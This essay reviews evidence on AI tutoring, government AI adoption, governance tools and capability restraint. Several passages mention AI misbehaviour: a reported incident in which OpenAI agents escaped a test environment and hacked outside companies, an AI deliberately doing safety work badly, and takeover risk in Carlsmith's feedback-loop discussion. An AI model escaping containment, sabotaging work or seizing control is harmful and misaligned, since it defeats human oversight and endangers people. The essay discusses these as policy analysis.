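*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most encouraging results, from a World Bank trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A lottery decided which pupils, aged about 15, could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks in the summer of 2024. They worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher supplied the opening prompt and kept them on task. Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

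The trial compared up to 18 hours of supervised English practice with AI to no extra lessons, so a teacher with a good workbook might have achieved some of the same gain. Of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery, only 759 sat the final test, and those who lost the lottery were more likely to be missing. The gain remained after the team corrected for this, but leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the whole test (English, AI knowledge and digital skills) from 0.31 to 0.16.

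De Simone and colleagues equate the result with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This implies that an ordinary year adds only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which is partly why the gain looks so large when expressed in years. They project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of sessions, assuming that each extra session helps as much as the one before. Nobody has tested this, and a much longer trial in the United States gives reason to doubt it.

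In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. They believe this is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. They assigned struggling students in randomly chosen grades to practise maths on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions without supplying answers. Struggling students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, often with other software. The students with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, or an estimated 0.14 for a full second year of active participation. Earlier research suggests that the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI would have done about as well.

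The likely reason is that students mostly ignored the tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khanmigo was free, on the screen and part of a compulsory session, so lack of access can't explain the low use.

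The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without the tutor, so Khanmigo may have helped a little where students engaged with it. Even a small gain could be worth about $15 per student a year, since intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. But it would fall far short of students learning several times faster.

### What students remember without the AI

Students can also do much better with AI while learning less. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a study led by Hamsa Bastani, in which nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third with a version designed to give hints. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with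 the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Compared with the textbook group, students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did no better or worse on the test.

The practice sessions alone made it look as if the hint-giving tutor more than doubled learning. Fesler and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, with students doing better while they have AI and getting mixed results once they work alone.

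AI can produce lasting gains, though. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than those who hadn't. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about 76% of the original gain. They hadn't studied for longer, so they learned more per minute. They had spent less of the time writing and more of it reading and searching.

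Students who asked the AI to explain things kept their gains on the test, while those who had it write for them produced better essays on the day but lost that advantage a week later. Each test had only five questions. Some students with AI broke the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

A much larger trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at an American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, a bigger effect than the gain in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. It also lowered participation in the university's online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations. Perhaps students thought the tutor could replace the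 rest of the course.

Speed is a poor measure of learning, because students who finish faster may have skipped the work that teaches them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial learning platform and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee county as the Khanmigo study, students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately.

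### From a lesson to a workforce

In all these trials, somebody had already decided what students should learn. When AI changes which skills are useful, an education ministry has to choose new content, commission materials and retrain teachers, and then students have to complete the course. A three-year course produces its first graduates three years after it starts, however good their AI tutors are. If graduates of the new course replace 3% of the workforce each year, they take almost 17 years to make up half of it.

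Retraining people who already have jobs is quicker, but trainers still have to know what to teach them. Schools are struggling with that. At an event recorded in Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), Sha Sajadieh, lead author of Stanford's AI Index, said that more than 80% of students use generative AI for schoolwork. Fewer than half of schools have policies on it, and only 6% of teachers feel prepared.

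The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a trial with 464 teachers in 108 English schools in autumn 2025. One group could plan lessons with Aila, an AI assistant built around the national curriculum, while the other could use any AI tool except Aila. The group with access to Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, 49 minutes less than the other group.

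Aila helped the teachers plan lessons faster, but their use of it declined over the ten weeks, and fewer than one in five felt that it had meaningfully influenced their teaching. New teachers benefited most. Experienced teachers often preferred to adapt their existing plans, while Aila was mainly designed to write new ones.

Using AI may not make teachers teach better. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a Turkish private school chain, which the researchers titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". Sungu, one of the researchers, suspects that teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little work of their own. Meltzer (2026) notes in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* that students can also lose motivation when they know that their teacher used AI.

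Khan Academy itself took almost three years to adjust its AI tutor, Khanmigo. It launched the tutor in 2023, and students had to click an icon to open it until January 2026, when Khan Academy made it open by default. A broader redesign followed because students weren't seeking help on their own. Oreopoulos and Low report that the organisation's leaders called the tutor "a non-event" for most students. Khan Academy had early access to GPT-4 and strong reasons to move quickly, but it still had to see that students weren't using the tutor before it knew what to change.

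Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that the share of US federal technical job ads mentioning AI skills rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024. The figure then fell within months as the second Trump administration cut the workforce. Many of the AI specialists agencies had recently hired were still on probation and so were easy to dismiss, though nobody knows how many left.

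### The minutes that officials save

Governments can also give existing staff better tools. In late 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 officials for three months. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that the officials saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

The 26-minute figure comes from officials' own estimates in a survey. People can't easily judge how long an email would have taken them without help, and those who enjoy a tool probably overestimate the time it saves. Even if the figure is right, 26 minutes is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. If officials spent all of it on more of the same work, they would work 1.06 times as fast.

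The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences in its own trial over the same autumn. Its 2025 evaluation looked more closely at particular tasks, comparing people with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better, and saved a very small amount of time on emails. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel. Most users liked the tool. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, but it hadn't designed the evaluation mainly to test that, and Copilot has changed a good deal since.

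AI can save officials time without increasing their office's output. Twenty-six saved minutes may come in ten pieces, each too short to start another task. An official may use the time to improve a paper that was already good enough, or to leave on time, which is a benefit but doesn't speed up any decision. Some of the time saved may also be lost by a colleague, who now has longer documents to read.

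The time saved may also belong to people who aren't holding up the work. If each member of a team of 12 saves 26 minutes a day, the team gains 5.2 hours, about 70% of another colleague's working day, but the gain is spread across 12 people with different jobs. If the team's decisions are waiting for its only lawyer, a manager has to find tasks that the others can take from her, and perhaps change who is allowed to sign what. Copilot doesn't do this reorganisation, which is also a form of adaptation.

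### Why governments may fall further behind

The adoption gap is the difference between how much companies and governments use AI. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the US federal government is behind the private sector and will probably fall further behind. Vaintrob cites job advertisements, which were four times more likely to involve AI in the private sector than in the public sector. Within the government, the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of AI contracts, so civilian agencies accounted for at most 30%.

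Most of the reasons government agencies are slow to adopt AI are older than AI. Agencies have too few technical staff, old computer systems, strict security needs and burdensome legal requirements, and they have trouble funding and buying software. An official who tries something new gets little reward if it works and a lot of blame if it doesn't. AI adds another difficulty because it needs organised, accessible data, and much of the government's data is sensitive, scattered or still on paper.

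Companies that don't adapt will lose customers to competitors. Some companies get early access to new models. Those that use AI well gain money and experience that make the next system easier to adopt. Vaintrob expects AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to be especially hard to fit into government.

She also points out that a constant delay can produce a growing gap in capability. Suppose the longest task an AI agent can do doubles in length every six months, and an agency always runs 18 months, or three doublings, behind companies. When companies' agents can do eight-hour tasks, the agency's agents can do one-hour tasks, a difference of seven hours. Eighteen months later, the companies' agents can do 64-hour tasks and the agency's agents can do eight-hour tasks, a difference of 56 hours.

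The companies' agents can still do tasks eight times as long, though. That ratio may be the better measure for an agency that has to check the companies' work, since it determines how many pieces the agency has to break each task into. The ratio stays the same if progress is steadily exponential. But if the doubling time falls to three months, the same 18-month delay covers six doublings, and the ratio rises from eight to 64. Vaintrob's argument is therefore strongest in the case that worries people most, where AI speeds up its own development.

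Vaintrob thinks a government that falls this far behind might be unable to test advanced models or enforce rules on their developers. It could also lose power to companies, or to whichever part of the government adopted AI first. She is just as worried about a rushed attempt to catch up. After a major hacking attack or an embarrassing failure, leaders might order agencies to automate at once. The agencies would have less time for testing and security, and their first systems would be more powerful than those they could have learned on earlier, which would make failures more dangerous. They might also have fewer suppliers to choose from.

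Gradual adoption would let agencies make their mistakes with weaker systems. Vaintrob recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and modernising data systems, since these make adoption faster and safer. In case the government adopts AI too late, she suggests preparing teams of outside experts whom it could borrow in an emergency. She accepts that adoption also has dangers: someone could tamper with the systems, agencies could rely on them too much, and other countries could see it as a threat and speed up their own programmes.

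### Objections to faster adoption

Several online commenters on the essay were unconvinced. The most important objection was that governments lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the competence. The commenter who raised it thought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, was competently written, but the state's governor vetoed it in 2024. Vaintrob replied that governments need both and aren't on track to have the competence.

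## Building governance tools first, or slowing capabilities

Even a well-prepared agency can adopt only tools that already exist. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue that people shouldn't wait for the market to supply them. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they propose identifying the AI applications that would help humanity avoid extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and building those sooner. This is a form of differential acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up protective or coordinating technologies relative to dangerous ones. Others would slow the dangerous technologies instead.

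### Bringing a tool forward by a few months

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe three groups of tools. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, help people work out what is true and what is likely to happen. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. For example, software might search for a deal that both sides prefer, or check that a country is complying with a treaty without revealing its secrets. Risk-targeted tools deal with one danger directly, for instance by automating AI safety research or watching for new pathogens.

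They don't claim that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades, because companies tend to build valuable products fairly soon after they become possible. But companies take time to do this, and they leave some tools unbuilt. Extra effort might gain only weeks or months on a tool that many companies already want to build, but it could gain many months or even years on one that has few paying customers or that hardly anybody has thought of. A treaty inspector that rival governments both trust would probably fit both of those descriptions.

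A few months can matter a lot if they change which capability arrives first. Suppose AI that can design dangerous viruses arrives in March, and AI that reliably screens orders for synthetic DNA arrives in May. Speeding up the screening AI by three months would bring it to February, before the AI that can design the viruses.

There are several ways to get governance tools into use sooner. People can collect the data a tool needs and write tests of its performance, since developers make the fastest progress on tasks they can measure. They can build scaffolding, the software that lets an existing model do a particular job. They can persuade AI companies and governments to devote computing power to these tools. They can also remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface or an institution that isn't ready to adopt the tool.

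For governance, better tests may be the easiest place to start. A shared test of bill summaries, for instance, would give developers a target and agencies a reason to trust a tool that did well.

How much an early tool helps depends on how much it speeds up the whole process. In the earlier example of a rule with 30 months of work left, tools that made officials 1.25 times as fast left a safety margin of 9.6 months. If the tools arrive six months earlier and nothing else changes, the margin grows by 6 × (1 − 1/1.25), or 1.2 months. If the tools double the speed of the work, arriving six months earlier adds three months.

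Raising the speedup from 1.25 to 2 while keeping the original arrival date adds 5.4 months. In this example, making the tools more effective helps more than releasing them earlier. Much of that improvement would have to come from agencies reorganising their work, which is slower and less exciting than building software.

A practical advantage of differential acceleration is that one organisation can often start alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many others to agree. In 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, and that more than half might eventually do so.

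### Which tools exist

In 2026, Forethought published design sketches of tools that it thought developers could build fairly soon. The tools included on-demand forecasts and scenario plans, software that quickly shows a group where its members agree, and ways to monitor an agreement while keeping each side's data confidential.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains why many such ideas haven't been carried out. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was that the models weren't good enough. Many useful epistemic tools would now probably work with existing models, but nobody has put in the effort to build them. This supports the case for differential acceleration, because extra money and staff could make a difference without any advance in AI.

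Most existing tools give answers that people can check. Forecasting bots now roughly match teams of professionals, and British government departments have used AI to sort responses to real consultations. AI companies also use models in safety work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, says models already grade outputs during training, label parts of neural networks and look for signs of cheating in other models' written reasoning.

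The tools that would matter most for slowing AI down, those for coordination and verification, are among the least ready. In experiments, systems such as the Habermas Machine have helped groups agree on general statements, but they haven't negotiated laws. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls the science of verifying AI agreements "nascent" and adds that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

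Forethought expects AI to take over much of the work of building tools as well. An organisation with a lot of computing power could then design, program and test a good tool much faster than people can today. But computing power is expensive, so the best tools might belong to whoever has the most money. People would still have to trust a tool before they relied on it. Developers would also need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is fairly easy for forecasts and very hard for policy advice.

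One argument for waiting is that tools may soon be cheap to build. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that some current work will soon be obsolete. Forethought replies that some preparation happens at human speed, however much AI labour is available later. For example, a ministry might one day want a tool that learns from ten years of its own decisions and their results, but if the ministry never kept those records, it can't produce them in a month.

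Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could also help a small clique gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Tools that make commitments binding could let a group threaten its opponents more credibly, or let humanity lock in a choice before it is wise enough to choose well.

Forethought warns of a similar danger it calls trust lock-in. People come to rely on a mediocre or biased tool, the tool keeps recommending itself, and better rivals can't displace it. Forethought proposes supporting tools that outsiders can audit. Audits would slow adoption somewhat. The delay might not be worth it for software that sorts public comments, but it clearly would be for software that decides whether a country has broken a treaty.

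### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith shows why a head start for protective tools might not last. In his capabilities feedback loop, AI systems do AI research, which produces better AI systems that do the research faster. In his safety feedback loop, people use AI that is already safe to improve methods for making AI safe, estimates of how risky it is, and society's ability to restrain its development. Those improvements let people safely use more capable AI, which helps with the next round of improvements. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

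The capabilities loop, in which AI helps build more capable AI, has already started. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By November, some people expected AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as the summer of 2027 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

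Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety and restraint but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions, such as stronger cybersecurity, widen the range. He suggests that if people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, the sweet spot may be the best time to use it. During a year's pause then, people could work with powerful AI. If they paused before AI was useful, humans would do most of that year's work themselves, and if they paused after the sweet spot, they would be working alongside systems that could take over.

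Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to pause. Early restraint could make later restraint easier, since governments and companies would have practised it and built the necessary infrastructure. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a developer that races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment. Different uses of AI might have different sweet spots. Coordination may need less capable AI than safety research does, so the best time to build negotiation tools could come earlier.

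Some researchers think there is no safety loop to rely on. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture, and colleagues, who argue that people need aligned AI before they can safely and effectively use AI to solve alignment. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought that humans should first enhance their own intelligence, which would probably require a long global pause.

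Carlsmith takes three versions of this objection most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI has done safety work well. A power-seeking AI may do the work badly on purpose. And any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. Even if there is a stage at which AI can help but can't take over, progress might pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit.

The danger of takeover seems least relevant to everyday governance tools, because software that sorts comments or checks cross-references needs no abilities beyond those of models that governments already use. The difficulty of judging an AI tool's work matters much more. An official can check a summary against the original document, but she may have to wait ten years to check a prediction that a treaty will still be working then. Bad long-term advice would also be easier to hide than a bad forecast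 about next month.

Governance is slow even with honest and capable AI. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months and helps build the next one. Eight generations arrive while an agency makes a 48-month rule, and four still arrive if AI tools double the agency's speed. An automated safety laboratory could complete many experiments in that time, so Carlsmith's argument supports automating safety research more strongly than it supports relying on faster lawmaking. He says that restraint is an especially political problem, and so plausibly harder to solve with large amounts of AI labour.

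### The case for holding capabilities back

In a 2026 essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues for what he calls capability restraint, steering or slowing AI development when safety requires it. Safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. If making the next generation of AI safe takes two years and people have only one, they will fail. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint who admit such cases are realistic have, in effect, no plan for surviving them.

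A single company can restrain itself by using a lead over its rivals to work on safety, or by dropping out of the race if it thinks the risks are too high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Axios that the company paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. But a pause at one company doesn't stop the others, and a small lead leaves little time for safety work. Carlsmith is therefore most interested in collective restraint, through domestic regulation or international agreements.

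How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly safety improves during it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith assumes that existential risks other than AI add about 0.1% a year. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both. This is the assumption least favorable to delay in this simple model. Another year of delay benefits people alive today if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For humanity's long-term survival, the threshold is about 0.1 points.

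If a year's delay cut the risk from 20% to 15%, it would easily pass both tests. A later year of delay that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would fail the test for people alive today and only just break even for humanity. Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for several years. But because waiting has risks too, he criticises advocates who would keep a pause in place until someone had something like a proof of safety.

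Many people who build frontier AI want the option to slow its development. In late July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

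An early copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,171 signatures. Josh Gottheimer's office reported more than 1,300 by 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), and Leicht and Singer report nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but most employees didn't sign it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an early count of about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

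The letter calls for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown now, so people who disagree about when to use them could all sign it. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of support for an actual pause. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter played down the danger, because he doubts that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording, but thought this was about the strongest that so many senior people would sign.

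In September, company leaders Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk went further and asked the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). China's foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering", a response that Leicht and Singer think probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had endorsed the employees' letter in August, but the federal government doesn't seem to have started the international effort the letter requested.

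The closest thing to an official response is an accord that Trump published on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. In December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadline for hiring safety auditors is the end of the year, and that those for control standards and board reviews are in January.

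Amodei has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to check whether they are keeping to an agreed pace. The new auditors could gain useful experience for that job if they get enough access to internal models and records. Auditors don't slow development by themselves, though. The companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as the capabilities of new models or the share of computing power they use to develop them.

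### Cost, competition and enforcement

A slowdown would be expensive. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, so the losses could reach far beyond the AI companies. People would also wait longer for any medical advances that better AI would bring. Trump's main objection is strategic. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays ahead.

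Axios calls this competition a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it might be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose you value a world led by your country at 100, one led by the rival at 40, one you share at 70, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 to you (half of 100) and holding back is worth 63 (90% of 70), so holding back is better for you. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 16, so you would probably rush as well. In this case, a reliable way to check what the rival is doing could change the outcome.

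The result depends on how much each side dislikes sharing power. If a side values a world led by its rival at 0 and a shared one at 50, holding back is worth 45 to it and rushing is still worth 50, so it does better by rushing even if it is sure the rival won't. A government that doesn't believe AI could cause extinction has even less reason to hold back, and better verification wouldn't persuade it.

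Enforcement is easier for computing power than for ideas. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. If the leaders pause and a secret project has a fraction f of their computing power, it catches up after

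8 × log₂(1/f) months.

A project with 10% of the leaders' computing power would need about 27 months to catch up, and one with 1% would need about 53. A pause might slow algorithmic progress because fewer people would be working on it, but automated research could speed it up. If the computing power needed halved every four months, the project with 10% would catch up in just over a year. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power might hold for a few years but probably not for decades, although the early years would be the most valuable for safety research.

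Stricter enforcement could create new dangers. Finding every secret research project would take extremely intrusive surveillance. International inspectors who judged whether a new model was safe might have to see valuable algorithms, which they could leak to a rival government. Countries could avoid such leaks by merging their projects or letting one power enforce the rules, but either option would concentrate power. Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.

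Domestic rules avoid some of these problems, because a national regulator already has authority over the companies and doesn't need to build AI itself. Hashim and colleagues report that California's November 2026 proposals included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. Rules like these could slow a race between American companies, but not one between countries.

### Combining tools and restraint

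In the ratio c·L/g, halving the speed of capabilities has the same effect as doubling the speed of governance. For a process that used to last three years, with capabilities advancing three times as fast as before and governance still at its old speed, either change lowers the ratio from 9 to 4.5.

| Change | c | g | Old-pace years of AI progress meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest tools, no restraint | 3 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
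| Restraint alone | 2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Better tools alone | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the combination brings the total back to the original three years. Tools alone would have to make governance three times as fast from end to end, which looks very hard because so much of the process is negotiation and waiting. Restraint alone would have to slow capabilities from three times their old pace to 1.2 times. Partial success at both may be easier than relying on either one alone.

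The two strategies also deal with different kinds of delay. Tools can speed up officials' work, but they can't shorten processes with fixed timelines, such as notice periods. A pause in AI development lets those processes finish without AI moving further ahead. In a 12-month pause, officials could do 12 months of ordinary work without useful tools, 15 months' worth if tools made them 1.25 times as fast, and 24 months' worth if tools doubled their speed.

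People could still waste a pause, as Congress wasted the 27 months it took to correct its tax law. A government that wants a pause should therefore decide beforehand which rules it will write, which safety questions researchers will try to answer, and what would justify ending the pause.

Some governance tools would also make it easier to slow capabilities. Software or hardware that could prove a laboratory was keeping to a limit, without revealing its algorithms, would make agreements easier to reach and enforce. So would tools that help rival governments find terms they can both accept. If restraint is worth having, these tools probably deserve funding before another drafting assistant, even though they are harder to build and have fewer obvious customers. Companies could start testing them on one another now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in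 his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like laboratories to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.
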